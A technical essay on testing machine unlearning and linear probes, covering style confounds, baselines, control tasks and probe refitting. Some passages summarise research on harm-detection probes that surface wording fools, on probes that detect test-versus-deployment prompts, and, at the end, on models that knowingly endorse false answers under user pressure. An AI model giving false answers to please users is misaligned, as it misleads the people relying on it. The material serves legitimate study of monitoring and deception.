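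### The same mistake in membership inference

This problem arose earlier in research on membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. Developers sometimes use these attacks to audit unlearning. To score an attack, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not. For large models, they usually collect the two groups separately, as a tester might collect forget and retain texts.

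Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight such datasets. On every one, a "blind" classifier that never used the model did better than the best published attack. WikiMIA, for example, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages after the start of 2023. When 5% of non-members were wrongly flagged as members, the best attack found 43.2% of the members, a rule that only looked for dates found 52.3%, and a bag-of-words classifier found 94.7%. The published scores are therefore not evidence that the attacks extracted anything from the models.

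Several details of their work carry over to forget and retain sets:

- **Shared authors.** On a dataset of book extracts, the bag of words had an AUROC of 0.914. When no author appeared in both the training and test parts, it fell to 0.803. Names of characters had supplied some of the accuracy, but most of the difference between the groups remained.
- **Small gaps in time.** One group of researchers took members and non-members from consecutive months of scientific papers. Papers from the later month were still about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from a particular conference.
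- **Unusual items.** The makers of an image-caption dataset chose members and non-members that were hard to distinguish on average. A blind rule based on rare words and characters still found 8.9% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate, against 2.5% for the best attack.

The caption dataset illustrates why average accuracy, or a plot in which the two groups overlap, is not enough to show that the groups match. A tester should also check how many forget items the text-only classifier can identify with very few false positives, because a few odd items can produce a spurious result in a small test.

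Later work uses this check and tries to correct for the differences it finds. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies the check directly to unlearning. Before comparing unlearned with held-out images, it trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart, using features from a separate vision model, and checks whether accuracy is near 50%. For text, it measures the overlap in words and seven-token sequences within the part of each sample that the test uses. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) defines memorisation as the causal effect of including an item in the training data, and derives estimators that adjust for differences between included and excluded items. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) models how the scores of known non-members vary with the kind of data, and uses this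 to estimate what non-members would score if they resembled the training data.

*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) offers the most useful of these ideas for probes. It repeats the whole test on a model with entirely different training data and counts only the excess accuracy on the target model. For forget and retain probes, a never-taught reference model serves the same purpose. It sets a stricter baseline than a bag of words because it shares the target model's general knowledge of language. Testers without such a model must rely on weaker baselines.

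### Changing the content and the style separately

A text-only baseline shows that a shortcut exists. To find out whether a probe uses it, the tester has to change either the style or the content while keeping the other fixed.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, did both with probes that detect malicious requests. They trained each probe on final-layer activations from one set of malicious prompts and one set of ordinary instructions. On new prompts from the same sets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. A classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%.

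The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the new prompts as benign. Finally, GPT-4o paraphrased these harmless prompts to remove the phrasing typical of the malicious set. The table gives the accuracy for one of the malicious sets, AdvBench, with benign training data from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

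| Model | Original prompts | Harmless content, same phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes still flagged most of the harmless prompts with the original phrasing as malicious, with accuracy between 8% and 37% across all four malicious sets and two benign sets. Single alarming words also misled the probes, which flagged 40 to 80% of safe questions containing such words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Probes on the first, middle and last layers all did badly on malicious prompts from an unfamiliar set, so choosing a different layer would not have solved the problem.

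When Wang and colleagues asked the same models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, so the probe result does not show that the activations lack information about harm. The training data is a more likely explanation. It contained no harmless requests in the malicious format, so training did not penalize a probe for relying on the format. Some of the replaced prompts were also written in odd English, which may have affected the results.

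A later experiment supports this explanation. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. Each test used a group of prompts whose alarming words did not appear in the training prompts. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. But on prompts from other sources, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20 depending on the model, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. Balanced training data had improved the probes, but they still relied partly on surface cues, and testing on XSTest alone would have overstated their performance.

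For forget and retain sets, the strictest version of the test reverses the pairing of subject and style. With the 2 by 2 dataset of virology and geology texts, the tester can train a domain probe on virology abstracts against geology encyclopedia entries, then test it on virology entries against geology abstracts. A probe that relies entirely on subject will score near 100%, and one that relies entirely on style near 0%, because every style cue now points to the wrong subject. A score around 50% means that subject and style are pushing the probe's predictions in opposite directions, not that the activations contain neither.

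To apply the same swap to an intervention, the tester rewrites the forget facts in the style of the retain set and the retain facts in the style of the forget set, then measures both again. If the damage follows the style rather than the facts, the intervention responds to a kind of document.

Testing one alternative style is not enough to rule out style as the explanation. Noël kept the task text identical to the byte and combined six ways of presenting a prompt as a test with six ways of presenting it as ordinary use. Each of the 36 combinations gave a direction for detecting tests. Across four sizes of the same model, the correlation between the detection score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending only on the wording. Two directions built with the same wording but different items were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9995), while two built with different wordings had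 a similarity of only 0.37. Adding more items in the same style would have made each result more precise without resolving the disagreement between wordings.

### Running the probe on an untrained network

A randomly initialised network has the same architecture as the model under test, but its weights are random and untrained. A probe can still score above chance on its activations, because each token has its own random vector and the layers preserve some information about which tokens were present as they mix these vectors. The score measures how well a probe can do using only the text and the architecture.

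Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, used this control when testing whether a model's activations show that it has memorised a passage. They compared memorised texts, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, with paraphrases in the same style that the model had not memorised. The real licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its paraphrase begins "Permission is explicitly denied". A probe trained and tested on one such pair could separate the two texts by their wording alone, so they trained on all the pairs except one and tested on the one left out.

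They also measured how well the same procedure separated two unmemorised paraphrases from each other. This gives the accuracy that differences in wording can produce when memorisation plays no part. In the middle layers it reached roughly 0.7 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in Mistral-7B, a model with 7.2 billion parameters, although 0.5 is chance. They subtracted it to get the memorisation gap:

gap = accuracy (memorised against paraphrase) − accuracy (paraphrase against second paraphrase)

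Averaged over the transformer layers, the gap was 0.35 in Pythia-70M (a 70-million-parameter research model), 0.19 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 in Mistral-7B. The random-network control used seven of the eight Pythia passages. On those seven, the mean gap was 0.32 in the trained Pythia-70M and 0.19 in the untrained one. The untrained model therefore showed nearly three fifths of the trained model's average gap, even after the correction for wording.

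The differences between layers are more convincing than the average. In the untrained network, the gap was largest after the first layer (0.33) and fell to −0.04 after the last. In the trained network, it peaked at 0.64 after the fourth layer and was still 0.24 after the sixth and last. Text features that survive random mixing can't explain a gap that appears only in the later layers, so the real evidence comes from those layers. The average for GPT-2 Medium is harder to interpret because it is about the same as the untrained Pythia's. Finding out how much of it comes from training would require testing an untrained GPT-2 Medium.

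Two more controls address style directly. On 19 legal passages that GPT-2 Medium had not memorised, a probe at the embedding stage, before any layer has acted, wrongly classified 93.9% as memorised. At layer 21 the figure was 14.9%, so the later probe could distinguish memorised legal text from legal text in general. The other control, on Pythia-70M, used 12 memorised and control continuations that shared a prefix and had matching token distributions. Probe accuracy ranged from 0.59 to 0.73 across layers, compared with 0.99 at the last layer in the main test. Some of the original accuracy probably came from vocabulary, although the new items may also have been harder for other reasons.

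To run the untrained-network control on forget and retain sets, the tester should use several random initialisations, since one may be unrepresentative, and compare the trained and untrained networks layer by layer. This complements a control task. Because the untrained-network control keeps the real labels, it can reveal a style difference that correlates with them, which a control task can't do because its labels are random and unrelated to the text.

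A related control keeps the trained model but removes the meaning of the direction. Noël took a published method that averages the differences between paired activations, and flipped the sign of each difference at random before averaging. The resulting directions had no consistent content, yet reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, partly because the method reports the best score from any layer, in either direction, which favours lucky results. The right baseline is therefore the score a meaningless direction gets under the same rules, which can be well above chance.

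### How equal damage produces unequal scores

None of these checks deals with difficulty. Take a model that answers 60% of the forget questions and 95% of the retain questions, and an intervention that harms both kinds equally. "Equally" needs a definition. One natural choice uses the log-odds of a right answer, also called the logit:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the answer is right. Lowering the log-odds by one means dividing the odds by about 2.72.

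| | Forget questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 60% | 95% |
| Odds before | 1.5 | 19 |
| Odds after | 0.55 | 7.0 |
| Accuracy after | 35.6% | 87.5% |
| Fall in percentage points | 24.4 | 7.5 |
| Fall in log-odds | 1 | 1 |

An intervention that lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 on every question is not selective, but it can look selective if only accuracies are reported. Accuracy falls from 60% to about 36% on the target questions and from 95% to about 87% on the retain questions. The retain accuracy falls less because those questions were easier to begin with. A small change in log-odds changes the probability of a correct answer, p, in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60% and 0.05 at 95%.

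The bias can also make a fairly selective method look indiscriminate. On SUITE's Challenger topic, the unaltered model answered 92% of the direct forget questions and 36% of the new retain questions from the nearer tiers. One logit of uniform damage would lower these scores to 81% and 17%, a larger fall for the retain questions. After NPO, the scores were 16% and 20.8%. On the log-odds scale, the forget score fell by 4.1 and the retain score by 0.8, so uniform damage of this kind is a poor explanation for NPO's effect on direct questions.

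Comparing changes in log-odds assumes that damage subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of every answer, which may not be true. If an intervention halves the log-odds instead, as it might by making the model less certain about everything, 60% becomes 55% and 95% becomes 81%. The easy questions then lose more on both scales. Matching the baseline accuracies is therefore the better remedy, because either kind of damage should then lower accuracy by roughly the same amount in the two sets. If the match is imperfect, the tester should report the change in log-odds beside the change in accuracy, and distrust a conclusion that holds on only one scale.

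An average can also hide the difficulty of individual questions. Suppose the model has a 99% chance of answering each question correctly in half the forget set and a 21% chance in the other half. The average is 60%, as before, but one logit of damage on every question lowers it only to 53%. If the tester can see the model's probabilities, it is better to calculate the change in log-odds for each question and average those changes. Otherwise, the forget and retain sets should match in both the mean and the spread of their baseline scores.

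Results near the ceiling or floor are hard to interpret on either scale. A model that is right every time has infinite log-odds, and near that point a single answer changes the log-odds too much. With 50 questions, moving from 48 right answers to 49 changes the log-odds by 0.71, while moving from 30 to 31 changes them by 0.08. Adding 0.5 to both the number right and the number wrong keeps the log-odds finite but can't restore the missing information. The floor is chance accuracy, which is 25% for a question with four options, so a retain set that starts at 30% has almost no room to fall. Probe scores also have a ceiling. Noël declined to compare raw scores on a set of harmful and harmless instructions because AUROCs close to 1 left almost no room for a difference.

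Passages have no right answer, so they need a different measure of difficulty. Rupa and Andy point out that a model gives predictable boilerplate a high probability whether or not it has memorised the text. To choose memorised passages from a known training corpus, they ranked 4,000 documents by the share of tokens the model could reproduce. The top 30 scored 98%, and the controls scored 35%. Predictable text is also easier to reproduce, so this ranking only partly separates memorisation from predictability. If a tester has a reference model that was never taught the passages, they can separate the two better by subtracting the reference model's loss on each passage from the target model's loss.

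### Selecting questions the model answered correctly

A tester creates another false finding by dropping the questions a model got wrong before an intervention and then using the same answers as the baseline. Some of the remaining right answers were lucky, and the model will probably get some of those questions wrong on a retest, so its score can fall even if the intervention did nothing. This is regression to the mean.

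A model that samples its answers might have a 90% chance of answering each of 100 forget questions correctly and a 50% chance for each of another 100. If the tester keeps only the questions the model answers correctly on a first run, about 140 remain (90 + 50), and the baseline is 100%. On a second run with no intervention, the model will get about 81 of the 90 and 25 of the 50 right, or 76% of the total. If the tester filtered only the forget questions this way, an intervention that did nothing would look highly selective, because the forget score would fall by 24 points while the retain score stayed at its average.

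A model that always gives its most probable answer will repeat itself exactly on the same prompt, so rerunning it can't show which correct answers were lucky. The luck comes from the wording, because the model may know a fact well enough to answer one phrasing of a question but not another. An intervention that shifts the model's activations slightly in any direction will make some of these borderline answers wrong. Hardly any answers will change from wrong to right, because the filter has removed the questions the model got wrong.

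The solution is to select questions using one set of phrasings and measure the model on another. The tester applies the same filter to the forget and retain questions, retests the unaltered model on new phrasings of the questions that remain, and uses this second score as the baseline. As a further check, the tester can apply a sham intervention, such as briefly fine-tuning the model on unrelated text or adding a little random noise to its weights, and see how far scores on the selected questions fall.

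Matching by baseline accuracy can reintroduce the same error. For example, a tester might select only questions that scored 70% from a forget pool that averages 90% and a retain pool that averages 40%. That score is unusually low for the forget pool and unusually high for the retain pool. If 60% of a question's distance from its pool's average persists on new phrasings, the selected forget questions will score 78% next time (90 − 0.6 × 20) and the retain questions 58% (40 + 0.6 × 30), a gap of 20 points. Using more phrasings per question makes the scores more stable, but it is safer to start with pools that have similar averages and to confirm the match on phrasings that weren't used to select the questions.

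### When style is part of the subject

A reasonable objection to this matching is that some features of style belong to the domain. Laboratory protocols have numbered steps, quantities and technical terms because that is how people record and use that knowledge. The word "bomb" appears in malicious requests partly because some of those requests are about bombs. If the tester rewrites every virology text as general encyclopedia prose, the test may no longer contain the knowledge that the developer wanted to remove, and an intervention that successfully removed it could appear to have failed.

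Strict matching can also produce a test that applies to very little data. Researchers compared papers from consecutive months to remove differences in date, but Das and colleagues note that the resulting dataset was suitable only for a very narrow subset of the data and that some differences between the months remained.

Unless the forget and retain sets are matched for style, a tester can't attribute the effect to the subject. Before running the test, the tester should separate incidental features of style from those that may be part of the subject. Length, date, source markers, page layout and question format are usually incidental, and the tester should match them in every version. Technical vocabulary and the structure of a protocol may belong to the subject, so the tester builds two versions of the forget and retain sets, a natural one that leaves these features as they are and a matched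 one that removes the differences.

In a made-up example, the intervention lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.8 on the natural forget items and by 0.3 on the natural retain items, a difference of 1.5. On the matched items, it lowers them by 1.1 and 0.5, a difference of 0.6. The tester should report both differences. The 0.6 does not depend on the disputed features. The other 0.9 depends on either style or knowledge that the rewriting removed, and the tester can't tell which from the two differences alone.

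If the unaltered model answers the rewritten forget questions about as well as the originals, the rewriting probably preserved the knowledge being tested, and the intervention's larger effect on the originals is mostly a response to style. If the unaltered model's accuracy drops sharply on the rewritten questions, they have lost part of the target knowledge or become harder to understand, and the smaller effect on them is little evidence of whether the intervention worked.

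Whether the matched or natural items matter more depends on the developer's claim. If the claim is that a model has lost its knowledge of virology, the developer needs to show an effect on the matched items, since knowledge should not depend on how a question looks. The natural items are enough to support the narrower claim that the model gives less help with ordinary virology requests, if the retain set includes harmless requests in the same technical style. The tester should choose between these claims before seeing either result.

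## Training and validating probes at each layer

Once the forget and retain sets pass these checks, the tester trains a probe at each layer of the unaltered model and repeats the measurement after the intervention. Mistakes at this stage usually produce a believable number instead of an error message, so the procedure needs its own checks.

### Choosing the token

Each token in a prompt has its own activation at every layer, and these activations carry different information. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word, using prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". In Qwen2.5-3B, probes that predicted the count within a single token were more than 90% accurate in the first layers. Probes that predicted the count for the whole word from the word's last token stayed above 80%.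 Accuracy for the same count was consistently below 80% at the last token of the prompt. Probing only that token would have underestimated what the model encodes.

The last token is the natural place for an answer probe because the model predicts the answer from there. Kaleem's probes use this token. But an intervention might stop a fact from reaching the last token while leaving it at the person's name, so the tester should also probe the end of the name.

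A passage has no answer position, so a domain probe usually takes the average activation over all the passage's tokens. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) instead uses a probe that learns how much weight to give each token in a phrase. Learned weights make a probe more flexible, but also more able to learn the task itself rather than rely on information the model already encodes.

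### Errors in extracting activations

The tester should extract activations with the same tokenizer, prompt template and special tokens used when the model answers the test questions. Kaleem found two violations of this rule in an earlier, unpublished version of the analysis, neither of which had produced a warning.

The first involved padding. To process several prompts together, software adds dummy tokens to the shorter ones until all have the same length. Left padding puts them before the prompt. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token according to its position, and the library Kaleem used counts the dummy tokens when assigning positions unless the user supplies the positions. After five dummy tokens, the first word of a prompt therefore gets the vector for the sixth position.

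For one forget prompt, the probability of the correct city was 99.9% when Kaleem ran the prompt alone and 1.9% in a padded batch. The taught model appeared to know 33% of the retain facts and 38% of the forget facts, but both figures rose to 100% when Kaleem numbered the positions from the first real token. This error can also look like selectivity. If the forget prompts are shorter than the retain prompts, they get more padding, and the error lowers their scores more. Models that encode only the relative distance between tokens are less vulnerable.

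The second error was that Kaleem put a start-of-text token before each prompt when extracting activations, although neither the fine-tuning inputs nor the question-answering prompts had included one. The probes and the answer tests therefore measured the model on different inputs.

Kaleem found a third hazard while running RMU on GPT-2. The activation at the first token had a length (norm) of about 3,000, compared with about 87 elsewhere, because attention heads direct spare attention to that token. Almost all of RMU's optimization went into moving this one vector. The model still answered every forget question, and its general prediction error rose.

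The first token's large activation can also spoil a probe that averages over tokens. In a ten-token prompt, the first token contributes a vector of norm 300 to the average, and the other nine together contribute at most 78. In a twenty-token prompt, the first token contributes 150. The average therefore depends on prompt length, so if forget and retain texts differ in length, a domain probe can use that difference to tell them apart. Leaving out the first token solves the problem and loses little, because in GPT-2 and similar models each activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the first contains nothing about the rest of the prompt.

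Three quick checks catch most extraction errors:

- Run a few prompts alone and in a batch. Their activations should agree apart from rounding.
- Pass the last layer's activation through the model's final normalisation and output layer. The result should match the model's own next-token probabilities. This also exposes mistakes in numbering the layers, since some libraries count the input embedding as layer 0.
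- If the intervention froze the lower layers, compare the activations there before and after. They should be identical.

### Fitting a probe at one layer

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) describe a complete procedure that also suits forget and retain probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had models reason in writing before answering a question, then copied single activations from the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. Their probe predicts whether a copied activation will lead to the right answer.

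The first step is to standardise the activations. For each number h_j in the activation, the tester subtracts the mean μ_j and divides by the standard deviation σ_j, both calculated from the training data only:

h̃_j = (h_j − μ_j) / σ_j

Otherwise, a few numbers that vary a lot would dominate the fit. The probe then converts a weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h̃ + b)))

Here w holds the weights and b is a constant. With w = (2, −1), b = 0 and h̃ = (1, 0.5), the weighted sum is 1.5 and p is 0.82. A probe that distinguishes 12 cities has a weight vector and a constant for each city. It calculates a sum z_c for each city c, and the probability of city c is e^(z_c) divided by the total of e^(z_k) over all 12 cities.

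Fitting the two-class probe means finding the w and b that minimise

J = −(1/n) Σ_i [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)] + (α/2)‖w‖²

where n is the number of training examples and y_i is 1 or 0 according to the correct label. The first term penalises confident wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, and α sets its strength. The penalty matters because activations usually contain more numbers than there are examples. With 48 people and six prompts for each, the tester has 288 examples of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, and an unpenalised linear probe can almost always fit them perfectly even if the labels are random. Training accuracy therefore says nothing about the model.

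To score every person without testing a probe on someone it trained on, the tester uses cross-fitting:

1. Divide the people into five groups, called folds. All prompts about a person go in the same fold.
2. Set one fold aside. Use the other four to choose α, by training on three of them and testing on the fourth, with each of the four taking a turn as the test fold.
3. Refit the probe on all four folds with the best α, and score the fold that was set aside.
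4. Repeat until every fold has had its turn, then combine the scores.

Mehrafarin and Konstas try eight values of α, from 0.0001 to 1,000, so probing each layer takes 5 × (8 × 4 + 1) = 165 fits. Kaleem uses four folds and repeats the whole procedure three times. The probes should use the same folds before and after the intervention, because otherwise different folds might account for a change in the score.

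Accuracy can be misleading when the classes are unequal. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, only 17% of the copied activations led to the right answer, so a probe that always predicted failure would be 83% accurate. Mehrafarin and Konstas balance the two classes in the training data, leave the test data in its natural proportions and report AUROC, which does not reward always guessing the more common class. To estimate the margin of error, the tester should resample people rather than prompts, as Kaleem does, because ten phrasings about one person are not independent observations.

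### Choosing the layer

Testing many layers and reporting only the best one inflates the result. Suppose the probes at all 12 layers of a never-taught model have a true accuracy of 10%, and the tester scores each probe on 48 people. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best layer would score about 17.5% on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but a tester looking for faint traces of a fact can't ignore it.

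The remedy is to choose the layer using one group of people and report the probe's accuracy at that layer on another. In a made-up example, a 12-layer model has learned the birth cities of 96 people. The tester uses 48 of them to choose the layer and the other 48 to measure the reported accuracy. Chance accuracy is 8.3%.

| Layer | Accuracy, selection group | Accuracy, reporting group | Control-task accuracy, reporting group |
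|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 21% | 17% | 9% |
| 8 | 60% | 56% | 7% |
| 10 | 83% | 75% | 9% |
| 12 | 79% | 79% | 8% |

At layer 2 the probe is at chance, so a linear probe can't extract the city from the last token there. Accuracy then rises steeply up to layer 10. The tester chooses layer 10 because it has the highest score in the selection group, and reports its accuracy as 75%. Layer 12 did better in the reporting group, but switching to it now would inflate the reported accuracy, which the split was meant to prevent. With 48 people, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the data can't show which of the two layers is better. The last column stays near chance, as it should if no person appears in both the training and test data.

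The tester should choose the layer on the unaltered model and keep it for the altered one. Choosing the layer where accuracy fell most would exaggerate the intervention's effect. The results should still include the full table for both models, because an intervention can remove a fact from one layer and leave it in another. Sometimes the choice of layer hardly matters. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested three late layers of LLaMA 3.1 8B, found average AUROCs of 0.819, 0.836 and 0.838, and reported the middle one. Testing whether the model uses the information at the chosen layer requires a different kind of experiment.

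### Control tasks

The control task of Hewitt and Liang keeps the activations and replaces the labels with random ones. For a task with 45 part-of-speech tags, they drew a random tag C(v) for each word v in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag:

f_control(x₁, …, x_T) = (C(x₁), …, C(x_T))

"Run" might get the adjective tag wherever it appears. A probe can do this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

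Hewitt and Liang found that linear and larger probes differ in selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task. They also found that dropout, the usual way of restraining a large probe, did not make it more selective. Dropout switches off random parts of the probe during training, and the selectivity of a probe with one hidden layer was 4.5 points without it and 4.1 with it. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

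Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from making words easier to identify, since a word's identity largely determines its part of speech.

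For an answer probe, the tester assigns each person a random city, uses it as the label for all prompts about that person, and trains a control probe with the same folds and penalties. If the folds are properly grouped by person, nobody in the test data appears in the training data, so the control probe should predict the random cities only at chance. A score of 60% probably means that the same people are in both sets, so the control task is mainly a test of the split.

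Datta and colleagues argue that they need no control task, because no word in their test data appears in the training data. This prevents memorisation but not shortcuts that also work on new words. For example, words with three e's tend to be longer than words with one, so a probe that detected only word length could beat chance.

### Criticisms of probe selectivity

A more basic objection comes from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and an activation R, meaning how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

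I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

The information that an activation R carries about a label T is H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains when the activation is known. Any probe q gives a lower bound on this information, H(T) − H_q(T | R), where H_q(T | R) is the probe's average prediction error. The most accurate probe gives the tightest bound, so on this view the tester should use the best probe available, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues call Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a representation that encodes the structure and a probe that has learned the task a "false dichotomy".

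The argument is valid for mutual information, but mutual information can't show whether the model itself links a person's name to their city, which is what an unlearning test needs to measure. If 12 cities are equally common, the uncertainty about a person's city is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. Each name in the dataset belongs to one person with one city, so anyone with the full list could look up the city from the name. An activation that identifies the name therefore has all 3.58 bits about the city, even in a model that was never taught the facts. A probe that has never trained on that person can test whether the model supplies the link, because the probe can't supply it.

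Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a word's label as the original sentence does. They say the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

Their argument is stronger against claims that a layer lacks information. A linear probe gives only a lower bound on the information in a layer, and when the probe fails, that bound may be loose. Before claiming that a layer no longer encodes the facts, a tester should therefore also try a probe with a small hidden layer, using the same folds and its own control task.

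Another proposal is to measure the gain over a simplified version of the activation, such as the word's identity without its context. In tests on eleven languages, BERT's activations gave higher estimates of part-of-speech information than word identity did in only five. Measuring the gain this way resembles using a text-only baseline, since both subtract what the tester could have learned without the model's processing.

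Li and colleagues found a different problem: control accuracy depends on the network that supplies the activations, not only on the probe's ability to memorise. They ran the part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A linear probe's control accuracy was 48.8% on the trained network and 35.8% on the random one. For a probe with a hidden layer, it was 69.6% and 45.7%. Training had made the words easier to tell apart, which also made random labels easier to memorise.

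An intervention could raise a probe's selectivity, the difference between its target and control accuracies, even as the probe recovers less of the target information. For example, if target accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and control accuracy falls from 30% to 15%, selectivity rises from 50 to 55 points. The tester should therefore run the control task on both the original and modified models and report both accuracies as well as the difference.

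### Shuffling labels within groups

Completely random labels can't reveal every shortcut a probe might use. Mehrafarin and Konstas knew that activations from early in the written reasoning led to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting an activation's position in the text and predicting the success rate for that position.

Two controls tested how much of the probe's performance came from position. The first gives all activations at a position the same random label, so a probe can do well only by detecting position. The second shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, which preserves the success rate at every position but breaks the link between labels and individual questions. At layer 29 of LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.836 for the real labels, 0.615 for the first control and 0.552 for the second. Position explained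 some of the probe's performance but far from all of it.

The real probe beat the second control on all 25 tasks in both models, although not always convincingly. On causal judgement questions in Qwen 2.5 7B, its AUROC was 0.524, only 0.042 above the second control and 0.021 below the first, which is little evidence of a linear signal.

The second control can be adapted to forget and retain probes. Real people's names may suggest their country, so the tester can shuffle birth cities among people from the same country. An Italian name will still be paired with an Italian city, but not with that person's own city. If the real probe does no better than this control, it is detecting the country rather than the person's birth city. For a domain probe, the tester can shuffle the forget and retain labels within each text format. If the data has equal numbers of research abstracts and encyclopedia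 entries, and 70% of the abstracts and 30% of the entries are about virology, a probe that detects only format can still reach 70% accuracy after the shuffle. Only accuracy above 70% can come from something other than format.

### Keeping or refitting the probe after the intervention

After the intervention, the tester can apply the old probe, with its original weights, means and standard deviations, or train a new one on the altered model's activations. The old probe tests whether the information is still in the same form, and the new one tests whether any linear form of it remains. Each probe can work or fail, so running both gives four possible outcomes. An answer probe works if it scores clearly above the level for a model that was never taught the information.

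| Old probe | Refitted probe | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The layer still encodes the answers in much the same form. If the model no longer gives them, the cause probably lies in later layers or at other tokens. |
| Fails | Works | The layer still encodes the answers, but the intervention has changed their form. |
| Works | Fails | Probably an error in refitting, such as too little data or too strong a penalty, because the refitted probe could have used the old weights. |
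| Fails | Fails | No linear form of the answers was found. The facts may be gone or encoded in a nonlinear form, or the layer may be badly damaged. The retain people help to identify damage. |

Cross-fitting trains a separate probe for each fold. The tester should save all the probes trained before the intervention, then score each person after the intervention with the probe that wasn't trained on that person's data.

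A probe trained on the original model can fail on the altered model because the intervention shifted the activations. Steering, for example, adds the same vector to every activation, which changes every score by the same amount. A two-class probe may then put all the items on one side of its threshold, and on balanced data its accuracy drops to 50%. Its AUROC does not change, because the scores keep the same order. The tester should report both measures, or subtract the altered model's mean activation before applying the original probe weights. If subtracting the mean restores the accuracy, the intervention only shifted the activations.

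The difference between the two classes' average activations is more reliable than a probe's weights for tracking how activations move, because a probe puts some weight on numbers that only cancel noise. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared five versions of each probe, one from each fold. The median cosine similarity between the two least similar versions was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 in both models for the difference between class averages.

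A refitted probe can also score too low. Kaleem used LEACE to erase the linear information about the cities from the forget people's activations, and a cross-fitted probe then scored 0% at every layer, although guessing would give 8.3%. This is probably because LEACE makes the average activation the same for every city across the whole group. If the Paris people in the training folds are slightly above that average in some direction, the Paris people in the remaining fold must be below it. The probe therefore learns a rule that is systematically wrong for the people it scores. To see whether an erasure works on new people, the tester should fit the erasure on one group and test it on another.

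### A forget set made of contrasting contexts

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, give a real example of activations that moved but stayed easy to separate. They wanted to remove a behaviour rather than a fact, namely giving a wrong answer under pressure when the model knows the right one. Most of their forget items pair a plain question with a pressured version, in which the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) sets agreement with the user as the goal and the user suggests a wrong answer. They include a pair in the forget set only if the model answers the plain question correctly and endorses the error under pressure. Other pairs use a persona with a reason to misstate a fact.

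Counterfactual distillation, the method being probed, trains the model to respond under pressure as it did without pressure. On held-out questions, deceptive answers fell from 66.6% to 0.7% in QwQ-32B and from 50.4% to 2.5% in R1, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Tang and Khanna took activations from the last token of each prompt at every eighth layer. Refitted probes separated pressured from neutral prompts with 93 to 99% accuracy, compared with 99% in the original models. They also calculated the direction from the average neutral activation to the average pressured activation in each original model, and measured how far the pressured activations lay along it. At layer 56, their average position changed from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in R1. At layer 8, the direction between the two kinds of prompt barely changed, with cosine similarities of 0.88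 and 0.95. The training therefore left the early encoding of the pressure mostly intact and pushed the later activations the opposite way. To predict an old probe's accuracy, a tester would also need the neutral prompts' positions along the direction, since both groups may have moved.

These are domain probes, and the pressured prompts contain extra instructions and a false claim, so the high accuracy doesn't show that the deceptive behaviour survived. A more relevant probe would predict the questions on which the original model gives in to pressure. Tang and Khanna tried this, but their probe's AUROC was at most 0.68 in QwQ and 0.58 in R1, too weak to show whether the signal survived the training.

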